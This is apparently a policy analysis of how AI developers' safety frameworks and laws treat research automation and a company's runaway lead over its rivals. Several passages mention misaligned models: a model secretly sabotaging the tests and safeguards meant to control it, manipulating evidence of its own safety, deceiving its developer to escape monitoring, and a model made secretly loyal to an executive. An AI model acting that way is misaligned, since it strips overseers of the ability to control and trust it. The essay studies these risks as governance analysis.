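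The two main reasons OpenAI gave for the change were its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research. All of these concern what a model might do or enable. OpenAI didn't say that getting too far ahead of its competitors would call for a new approach.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applied the existing framework when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18, described new processes, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Models now need a safety review before moving from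 research to internal deployment and again before external release. These practices change how OpenAI checks a model, but they don't redefine High or Critical self-improvement.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

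Altman and Brockman's reason is again human control, which they argue even a fully aligned system could escape if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. In a statement quoted in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, Altman wrote that the limits were needed to ensure "that people remain in control of the future". So OpenAI now accepts that alignment isn't enough to make AI safe, which is also a premise of the argument about runaway leads. But OpenAI wants to limit the gap between AI and people, while that argument is about the gap between one developer and the next.

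According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues in the proposal that commercial competition restrains power concentration, and that common standards would let companies keep building better models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. A runaway lead would remove the competition this argument relies on, but the proposed limits, as described, don't depend on whether any competition remains.

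A common limit might still reduce a lead, even if it wasn't designed to. If the leader couldn't go past the limit, its rivals would eventually catch up. A limit that only makes the leader wait has a weaker effect. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and every company needs four months to show that its safeguards are adequate. The leader reaches the limit in January and passes it in May, while the follower reaches it in July and passes it in November. The follower narrows the gap while the leader waits, but the leader is six months ahead again once both have passed. The lead would shrink permanently only if the follower could complete the process faster, perhaps by using the leader's safety research.

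OpenAI also wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text and could be used to compare companies. It has published its own models' perplexity trend to encourage a common measure of progress. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

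### Other developers

Amazon and Microsoft also have thresholds that cover AI research. METR's December 2025 survey did not list Meta or xAI among the companies with such thresholds.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research in 2025 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of advanced models that pose severe risks | Replacement of staff |
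| Microsoft | Part of "advanced autonomy", the ability to do expert-level work independently | What AI can do without people |
| Meta | None | Not applicable |
| xAI | None | Not applicable |

Amazon is concerned about what automated research might produce, such as better weapons or tools for cyberattacks. Neither its threshold nor Microsoft's depends on rivals' progress.

Meta and xAI have published no threshold of this kind, so they could automate all their research without crossing one. The omission matters less while both companies are behind the leaders, as they were in June 2026. But a company would have little incentive to add a threshold just after research automation had put it in the lead.

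### Pace is only half of a lead

All these thresholds measure the pace of progress or what AI can do in place of people, not a company's lead over its rivals. Suppose a company starts six months of ordinary progress ahead of its nearest rival. The table applies version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework to four possible years for this company. It assumes that the companies don't copy each other, that AI can replace the whole staff only in the second case, and that a doubled pace seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

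| What happens during the year | Lead at the end, in months of ordinary progress | Does the leader cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles both companies' pace | 6 | Yes |
| AI can replace the leader's whole research staff, but a shortage of chips keeps both companies at their old pace | 6 | Yes |
| AI makes the leader 1.8 times as fast, while the rival stays at its old pace | About 16 | No |
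| Progress would halve without AI; AI keeps the leader at its old pace, while the rival slows down | 12 | No |

The leader crosses the threshold in the two cases where its lead stays the same, but not in the two where its lead grows. In the last case, after two years the lead would reach 18 months, although the leader never went faster than before. This result depends on the rival getting no help from AI. If AI kept the rival at 80% of the old pace, the lead would grow by only about two and a half months a year.

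A company may also come close to a threshold without being far ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's best released model was almost level with OpenAI's in June 2026, a few months before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Unreleased models might have changed the order, but nobody could tell from a doubled pace alone who was ahead or by how much.

Pace still matters, because a faster pace turns the same head start into a larger capability lead. But two companies moving at double the normal pace would have the same status under a pace threshold, even if one were seven weeks ahead and the other a year ahead. The company a year ahead would be much more likely to alarm a foreign government or leave outside auditors without a comparable model.

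Developers still have good reasons to keep thresholds based on pace and replacement. Losing control of a model would be dangerous even if a competitor had an equally good one, and a threshold based only on distance from competitors would relax as soon as one caught up. A company can also measure its own pace more easily than it can measure a rival's unreleased models. Someone worried about runaway leads would therefore want to add a measure of distance and keep the other thresholds.

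Anthropic's policy requires it to report what it knows about how its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors if two conditions are met. Anthropic must have found that the industry's AI systems pose a high level of risk, and it must be justifying going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small. Judging a lead would require similar information. But under the policy, the comparison helps explain why Anthropic may continue, and no particular distance from its competitors would count as a reason to stop.

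## Why security and alignment safeguards leave the lead in place

When a developer crosses a research automation threshold, its framework calls for stronger protection of the model weights, better evidence that the model is aligned, and tighter limits on what outsiders can do with it. Developers chose these safeguards to address particular dangers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, says automated research could amplify biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. A company could guard against all of these and still pull further ahead of its rivals.

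### Security against theft

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers a company could probably stop:

1. Amateur hackers.
2. Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts.
3. Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
4. Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as the intelligence agencies of major powers.
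5. Those organisations' top-priority operations.

Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends level 3 security for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, because threat actors could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. But Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. It therefore doesn't think the risk of theft justifies security that would greatly slow innovation.

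The framework recommends security level 4, despite the cost, for models that can fully automate a research team's work. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly reach capabilities far beyond the framework's other thresholds, and there might be no effective defence.

All these reasons concern what a thief might do. RAND's levels also cover only theft, copying or imitation of weights, and RAND left misuse of legitimate access out of scope. A company could therefore reach level 5 without limiting what its own leaders do with the model.

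Preventing theft preserves a lead, and makes it longer if theft would have narrowed it. In the earlier example where progress keeps accelerating, a follower that copies half as fast can end up more than three times as far behind.

A lead also depends on research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of discoveries could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. Such discoveries are harder to protect than model weights, because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

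The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information they need. At the highest levels, a company might also have to isolate its buildings and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow the company's own research, so very strict security could reduce the leader's advantage.

According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and retired safety goals, the company built prototype environments to test how much isolated networks would reduce productivity. In May it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

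### Alignment with the owner's wishes

An aligned model does what its makers intend, so it will help them do research faster if they want that. Alignment may even speed up their research further, because a company that trusted its model could check less of the model's work. Anthropic's human reviewers already struggle to keep pace with the code Claude writes.

Developers can also intend a model to refuse some requests. Anthropic's rules already prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, "deliberately or inadvertently". Taken literally, this would cover an executive who ordered that a model be made secretly loyal to them. But a developer could instead argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe autonomously,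 which would not rule out a model that waits for its owner's orders.

Anthropic built a prototype that verifies whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model, but it wouldn't help if executives had approved the altered version.

Anthropic also reviewed a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. The company found nothing that existing checks had missed, so it stopped running the review routinely. It still plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, even if the deployment is only internal. A company moving at four times the normal pace would make about a year's progress in those 90 days.

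A model that followed a good constitution perfectly could refuse to help with a coup, which would remove one of the worst dangers of a lead. But it would have no reason to refuse the ordinary AI research that widens the lead.

### Limits on users and Google DeepMind's acceptance test

Developers restrict outside users with filters, identity checks and monitoring. Anthropic has made measurable progress on these safeguards. Its automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Better filters make a public model safer, but the developer can still use an unfiltered version itself. The filters could add to the developer's lead if they stopped competitors from using the model for research.

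Google DeepMind also distinguishes between outsiders and its own staff. For dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, it requires acceptable deployment safeguards only before external deployment. It considers background checks, access restrictions and other basic controls enough to address misuse by insiders.

Its rules for research automation are stricter. Once a model reaches one of the two research thresholds, the company must find that:

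- deployment safeguards have reduced the remaining risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, which it requires before external deployment and "high-risk internal deployment";
- the weights have the recommended level of security, or security that the company otherwise considers adequate.

High-risk internal deployment explicitly includes using a model to automate AI research, so Google DeepMind can't use a model this way without an internal review. However, the condition on deployment safeguards does not apply to "further development" of the model, so the company could keep training a more capable version before those safeguards were acceptable.

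The reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how severe related incidents have been. Once they accept the risk, nothing in the test limits how much the model may speed up Google's research or how far ahead Google may move. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, also criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment.

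The security condition has exceptions. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers use for similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A company with a runaway lead couldn't use the first exception, because no other developer would have a similar model. Publishing the weights would narrow the lead, but it would also give everyone access to the model.

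### Controls that reach the chief executive

Anthropic's framework contains a partial exception to this pattern, but only among its recommendations for the whole industry, not in the company's own plans.

Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to significantly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require an internal usage policy, along with controls or monitoring that prevent staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

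The closest measure in Anthropic's plan is a central record of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with the constitution. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set January 1, 2027 as the target date for moving towards such a system. Anthropic also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the record might be ready only just in time. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

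Records can reveal misuse but not prevent it, and they are useful only if someone independent reads them and can act. Warnings that went only to the chief executive would help catch a dishonest engineer, but not misuse by the chief executive.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3, the security standard it promises to maintain or improve, must protect against, because few employees would be able to steal a model. Controlling the chief executive is a separate problem from preventing theft, because an executive who can already use the model doesn't need to steal it.

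Anthropic has made a separate commitment that is more binding than the recommendation. It applies if the company has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its research automation threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument, "along the lines of" its industry-wide recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

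This is the strongest provision in Anthropic's policy for a company with a large lead, and it could bring into force controls on the chief executive. But Anthropic could resume at full speed once it had made the argument. If it was ten months ahead and spent four months on the controls, it would resume with a six-month lead. The controls would make it harder for an insider to abuse that lead, but they wouldn't stop the company from extending it.

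They would also depend partly on the person they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy itself can be changed with the board's approval. The LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes from this flexibility that "the central principle is trust".

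### Why the safeguards still matter

Security and alignment are still useful. Someone who steals a leading model avoids the expense of training it and pays only to run it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief can also use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

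Misalignment would make any lead more dangerous. If a model secretly worked against its makers, greater research ability would help it sabotage the tests and safeguards meant to control it. A company far ahead of its rivals might also be the only one with the expertise to notice the sabotage. Anthropic warns that AI systems could by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and recommends that developers consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

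Someone worried mainly about runaway leads might welcome weak security, because theft lets rivals catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a leak of research methods could erode a technological lead, but in some cases could also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

Theft of a model could narrow the developer's lead, but nobody can ensure that it won't also enable misuse. A government with large data centres could use a stolen model to automate its own AI research and close much of the gap. A criminal group with few chips couldn't do that, but it might still use the model for hacking. The original developer would keep its chips and expertise, so it might regain its lead while the criminals kept their copy.

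Theft could also make the race more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose lead shrinks has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

However, if strong security keeps governments from stealing a rival's model, which some players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise suggested doing, those that fear falling behind will have fewer ways to catch up without destroying something. This drawback is a reason to combine strong security with other ways of making a lead less threatening, rather than weaken it and let people whom nobody chose to trust obtain the model.

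### Measures aimed at the lead itself

A leader could narrow the gap by letting others use its model. In the earlier example where automation makes progress four times faster, early release halved the final gap. If the leader provides access through its own servers, it can keep its filters and monitoring, which it would lose by publishing the weights.

If the leader gave outsiders access through its servers, it would give up revenue and research advantage, and filters sometimes fail. Any chips it used to serve them would be unavailable for its own research, although that would also help narrow the lead. Rivals could also become dependent on a company that could cut them off at any time. Giving access only to auditors and government agencies would be safer and would help them check the company's claims, but it would do little to help competitors catch up.

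Anthropic's recommendations leave some room for sharing among careful developers. Anthropic suggests that if several companies were bound by a credible safety regime, they would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. It doesn't recommend that the leader share its weights with the other companies, but under such a regime they could all direct their strongest security against actors outside the agreement.

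A developer could also limit how much it uses its best model for its own research, for example by capping the computing power available to automated researchers or requiring outside approval before using a new model for research. In the fourfold example, a cap that held the leader to twice its old pace would leave it 1 unit ahead, instead of 2, when the follower reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind's review of high-risk internal deployments could enforce such a cap if reviewers also had to consider the company's lead. Anthropic has been more permissive. In a goal it retired in October 2026, it wrote that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" let staff temporarily use a new model before the model's alignment audit is finished.

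The main drawback of limiting developers' internal use of their models is that the same models also help with safety research and other valuable work. A developer that adopted a limit alone might lose its lead to a competitor that didn't. A limit would also need clear rules about what counts as AI research, since an engineer can use the same coding agent to fix a customer's product or improve the next model.

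Dividing control over a company's best model would make the company's lead harder to abuse but would not shrink it. The company could require several independent people to approve sensitive uses of the model, or give outside trustees the power to block them. RAND's level 3 measures already include approval by more than one person for access to weights.

Requiring more approvals slows decisions, including in an emergency. Divided control also conflicts with compartmentalisation, because independent overseers need information that a security team would rather keep from them. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control. Two hundred readers are still a substantial check, but if a company kept reducing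 the number for security reasons, a few executives could end up with exclusive access.

Divided control would reassure foreign governments less, because they may fear the country that holds the lead even if no single executive can misuse it. Slowing AI progress would address that fear more directly. If developers agreed to halve their pace, a six-month lead would represent half as much progress.

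Anthropic warns in its roadmap that "Speed itself could become an important risk factor", and it plans to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to. Its stated concern is that progress could outrun governance and safety measures, but a limit on pace that applied to all developers would also restrain leads, whatever its purpose.

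An agreed pace would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and a developer outside the agreement could overtake those inside it. Inspectors would have to detect secret research in data centres that also serve customers. Governments would also have to decide whose lead to limit. Anthropic wants policies that achieve safety without slowing AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. A limit designed that way might restrain competition between American companies but preserve the gap between the United States and China, which gives the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

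If the leader keeps its advantage, sharing the benefits could reduce how much others lose. In the earlier example of preventive war, a guaranteed 0.6 of the prize in each period would be worth as much to the rival as attacking, and the leader would still be better off than if it fought. For AI, the shared benefits might include a portion of profits, guaranteed computing power or cheap access to medical discoveries.

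A promise of future generosity would not be enough, because of the commitment problem. Chips delivered in advance, or shares held by an independent institution, would be harder to take back. They would be expensive, because the leader's investors would have to give up part of the return they expected. A rival could also use the chips to build dangerous AI of its own.

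## Telling governments when a research automation threshold is crossed

A government can't limit a company's pace, or check who controls its best model, unless it knows that the company has automated its research. The company might tell the government because it promised to or because the law requires it. These promises are weak, and most of the legal duties apply only after something has gone wrong or when a model goes on sale.

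### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to make the clearest promise to notify the government. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, its basic safety standard. The lower of its two research automation thresholds required ASL-3 security, so Anthropic would have had to notify the government if a model crossed it. A footnote added that if Anthropic didn't deploy a model publicly, it expected to share evaluation details with the government instead of publishing summaries.

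The promise set no deadline and named no agency. It also depended on the level of protection a model needed, regardless of the reason. If a model already needed ASL-3 because it might help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic later found that it had also crossed the research threshold, the company would not have to notify the government again.

The promise is missing from version 3.4. None of the eight governance commitments Anthropic lists there involves notifying a government. The changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention removing the promise, so it probably disappeared in version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026.

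Anthropic now promises to publish information instead. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, must also cover such models. These models include, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

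Unlike a private notice, publication has a deadline, and no single official can suppress it. But Anthropic can redact trade secrets and information that affects national security, and the 30 days start when the company concludes that a model has reached the threshold, which may be well after the model did. Anthropic's commitment to take extra precautions when it has a significant lead doesn't require it to tell a government about that lead.

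Google DeepMind makes a softer promise. If a model reaches one of the company's critical thresholds and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company will "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate government authorities where that would help make frontier AI safer. This may include the model's characteristics, its evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk.

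The word "unmitigated" limits this clause more than "aim" does. A model that had crossed the research automation threshold but was secure and well behaved would pose little unmitigated risk of the kind the framework covers, so Google DeepMind would have no reason under this clause to tell anyone. The clause is therefore least likely to apply when the company's lead is the main remaining danger.

OpenAI mostly ties its reporting to the law. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules, staff investigate an incident and then decide whether the company must report it. They also consider whether other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. The framework applies to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

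In September 2026 OpenAI also began disclosing cases of unintended behavior by its models, and released details of six earlier incidents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. This could help officials learn about dangerous models sooner, but incident reports would not cover a model that automates research as intended.

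### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the most capable models, and companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The table compares these three regimes but does not cover Illinois' SB 315.

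| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if people are in imminent danger | Included |
| California, SB 53 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The duty is specifically about them |
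| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company determines that it occurred | Largely follows California's approach |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Mostly outside the Act |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Mostly outside the Act |
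| EU Code of Practice | Release of a model in the EU | The EU's AI Office | Normally by the time of release | Not triggered |

California's definitions are narrow. A critical safety incident occurs when a catastrophic risk causes harm, when stolen or altered weights or a loss of control lead to death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

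An executive who used an obedient model to take over a government without bloodshed would probably fall outside these definitions. So would a foreign government's attack on the company's data centres, because the model would have done nothing.

California's SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force. A large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes under the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promised in that framework to notify the government when it crosses its research automation threshold, California could enforce the promise. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their safety policies separate from the documents they use to comply with the law.

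### One internal model under each set of rules

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an American company concludes that its newest model can do all its researchers' work at a similar cost. Only its own staff use the model. The weights are secure, tests suggest the model is aligned, and nobody has been hurt. The company's nearest rival is ten months behind.

California's government would probably be told first, but not quickly. Crossing the threshold isn't a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline for reporting one doesn't apply. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it sent its last summary on February 28 and reports every three months, the next is due at the end of May. At four times the normal pace, the company would make a year's worth of progress in those three months. The summary also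 only has to cover catastrophic risk, so a company that thought the risk was low could say so without drawing attention to how much of its research the model now does.

The state may pass these summaries to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 requires the company itself to contact the federal government only if people are in imminent danger and a federal agency is the appropriate authority.

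Nothing in this case would start New York's 72-hour deadline for urgent reports, which applies only if something goes wrong. The state's rules on internal use largely follow California's.

The European Commission might already know that the model exists. If the company plans to sell the model in the EU, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations. But that threshold measures computing power, and many models have passed it without automating anyone's research. If the company has no plans to release the model, the Act mostly doesn't apply. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model which builds the company's next product is essential to that product, but the company could reasonably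 argue that it isn't.

The company might give notice earlier under its own policy. Under Anthropic's rules, it would have to publish an analysis by March 31 if it judged the new risks to be significantly greater than those it had already analysed. Under Google DeepMind's rules, it would probably tell nobody, because it considers the risk mitigated. Under OpenAI's rules, it would report what the law required.

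The company would owe the same reports to the same offices on the same dates if its nearest rival were one week behind instead of ten months. Of the three policies, only Anthropic's has a commitment that depends on being ahead, and that commitment is about precautions.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, would have covered this model. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training of models above 10^26 operations, whether or not they released the models. Companies also had to report who held the weights, how they protected them and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

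The order didn't mention research automation or leads either, but under it every leading developer would have sent similar information to one place. A company can only guess how good its rivals' unreleased models are, whereas an office that received reports from every company could compare their models.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared measures

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures, which could eventually allow that comparison. According to NDTV Profit, the standards could cover how to measure AI capabilities and progress towards recursive self-improvement, how people should oversee automated research, and how serious an incident must be before a company reports it.

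InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) adds that some of the oversight rules would trigger an immediate review. This comes closer than any of the laws above to treating research automation as a reason to act before an accident. But the standards would be technical, and each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. OpenAI says they are not meant as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval.

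OpenAI again justifies the proposal by the need for human control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that any decision to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". Voters can't make an informed choice about a model they don't know exists, so this principle implies some form of notice, even if OpenAI has not proposed a legal duty to give it.

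A shared measure would also reveal how far one company leads another, whether or not OpenAI intends it to, because anyone who sees both companies' figures for the same date can compare them. How useful this is depends on who sees the figures. OpenAI wants to build on the existing network of AI safety institutes and names ten countries with institutes, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. China isn't on the list, although its government probably has the most reason to worry about an American lead.

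The proposal treats American leadership as an advantage in its own right. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes OpenAI's argument that leading now will determine whether the United States shapes the global framework or a fragmented one forms around it. OpenAI is arguing for leading on standards, not for having the best models, but a foreign government may doubt that the two are separate. It might then be reluctant to report its companies' progress to a system designed mainly by the country that is ahead.

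OpenAI has gone somewhat further elsewhere. Its policy goals include international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop, and it says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards with or without government support.

OpenAI's November proposal to limit superintelligence also implies some notice, because developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards to somebody. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. But InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI's proposal appeared a few hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of development.

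### The White House accord and the channel to Beijing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

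None of these reported terms requires anyone to tell the government that a model has crossed a threshold. The accord could still make such a model harder to hide. In the path from a lead to political power described earlier, the executives had to keep the model secret from nearly everyone. An auditor with real access would be one more person who could object, though the auditor might not be able to take those objections to the government.

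Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name for the talks, which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

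The incident channel could reduce the risk that officials mistake an accident for sabotage. If a Chinese training run failed, or an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials could ask what had happened before deciding that it was an attack. But governments would need to agree on when to use the channel. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national authorities, and proposed a common set that each government could apply under its own laws.

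A growing lead isn't an incident, so it would not fit such a channel well. The regular talks would suit it better, but they face the commitment problem, because American officials couldn't prove that a future administration would not use the results.

### Whether notice would make a lead safer

The best argument for requiring notice is that it gives a government time. If a company's software can make three years of progress in four months, an agency told at the start can use those months to fix weaknesses in its networks, find a second supplier for critical systems and ask who has access to the model. It would lose most of that time if it waited for a quarterly summary.

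Requiring notice would also make it harder to keep a plot inside a company secret. Executives who had to file a report would have to reveal the model or lie to a government, and if they lied, employees who knew the truth could expose a specific false statement. This works only if someone can check the report. Even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR was left with a wide margin of error. A one-page notice would give officials much less information, so they would also need the right to ask questions and inspect records.

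However, telling the government could help officials who would misuse the model. For example, a president who wanted to use it to stay in power would learn when it became worth seizing. Forethought suggests that companies also inform independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. This would make it harder for a president to take over the project, because the opposition would already know about it. It would help less if the president controlled the legislature or could have the notices classified.

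Each additional recipient of a notice makes a leak more likely. Spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and a state emergency office is a much easier target. The damage from a leak would depend on what the notice contained. Officials don't need to know how the model works to understand that a threshold has been crossed, so a notice could leave out research methods and give only the date, the number of people with access, the safeguards in place and the company's estimate of how fast its research is moving. A rival that stole the notice would learn that full automation was possible and which company's network to attack, but not how to copy the result.

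The effect on other governments is harder to judge. A public notice might persuade Beijing that it was running out of time, even if the company that filed it was only a week ahead of its competitors. A secret notice could be worse if it leaked, because Chinese officials would learn that Washington had known and said nothing, as they would expect if it planned to exploit the lead. Saying nothing is also risky, because a government that knows little about a rival's AI research may assume the worst.

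Publishing the size of the lead might calm some of those fears, but companies that learned they were nearly tied might take fewer safety precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is a reason to make the threshold public but keep the comparison between companies confidential. Companies would report their pace and their best internal results to a government body, which would calculate the size of the lead and share it with overseers but not with the companies.

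Such a rule would fill the largest gap in the current rules, because someone outside the companies would know how far ahead the leading company was. It would also put a great deal of trust in one government. The United States would know how far ahead of each other its companies were and could estimate their lead over Chinese companies, while China would have to rely on what American officials chose to tell it. If the motive for a preventive attack comes mainly from the gap between the two countries, notifying the US government does little to reduce that motive unless China can check at least part of what the US government has learned.

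## Conflicts of interest when a company judges its own lead

No government body yet calculates how far apart AI developers are, so a company that may be ahead has to judge its own position. The company, which earns money from being ahead, decides whether it has crossed a research automation threshold, how far behind its rivals are, and whether either fact calls for caution.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows the conflict most clearly, because in it the company says what it would do with a lead. Anthropic comes close to calling a lead a danger when it warns that rapid research could disrupt the global balance of power. In Appendix A, which contains its commitments about competitors, it treats a lead as time to spend on safety. In the introduction, it treats a lead as worth keeping, because if a responsible developer fell behind, less careful ones would set the pace.

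### Three views of the same ten months

Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead and needs four months to make its safeguards adequate. If it sees the lead only as time for safety, it should stop for four months, then resume with a six-month lead. If it sees the lead as a danger, the remaining six months are still a problem, and it should slow down further or help others catch up. If it sees the lead as something to keep, it should worry about giving up the four months, since a rival might be closer than it thought.

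A company could reconcile these views by aiming for a lead just long enough to finish its safety work, plus a margin for error. It would then need to set both a minimum and a maximum lead, and Anthropic's policy sets neither. A company that can't see its rivals' unreleased models will want a large margin, which a foreign government could easily mistake for an attempt to dominate.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, suggests another use for a lead in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw, whereas a company that is losing may seem to want a pause only to catch up. But this gives the leader a reason to keep its advantage until everyone else agrees, much as the United States planned to keep its bombs under the Baruch Plan.

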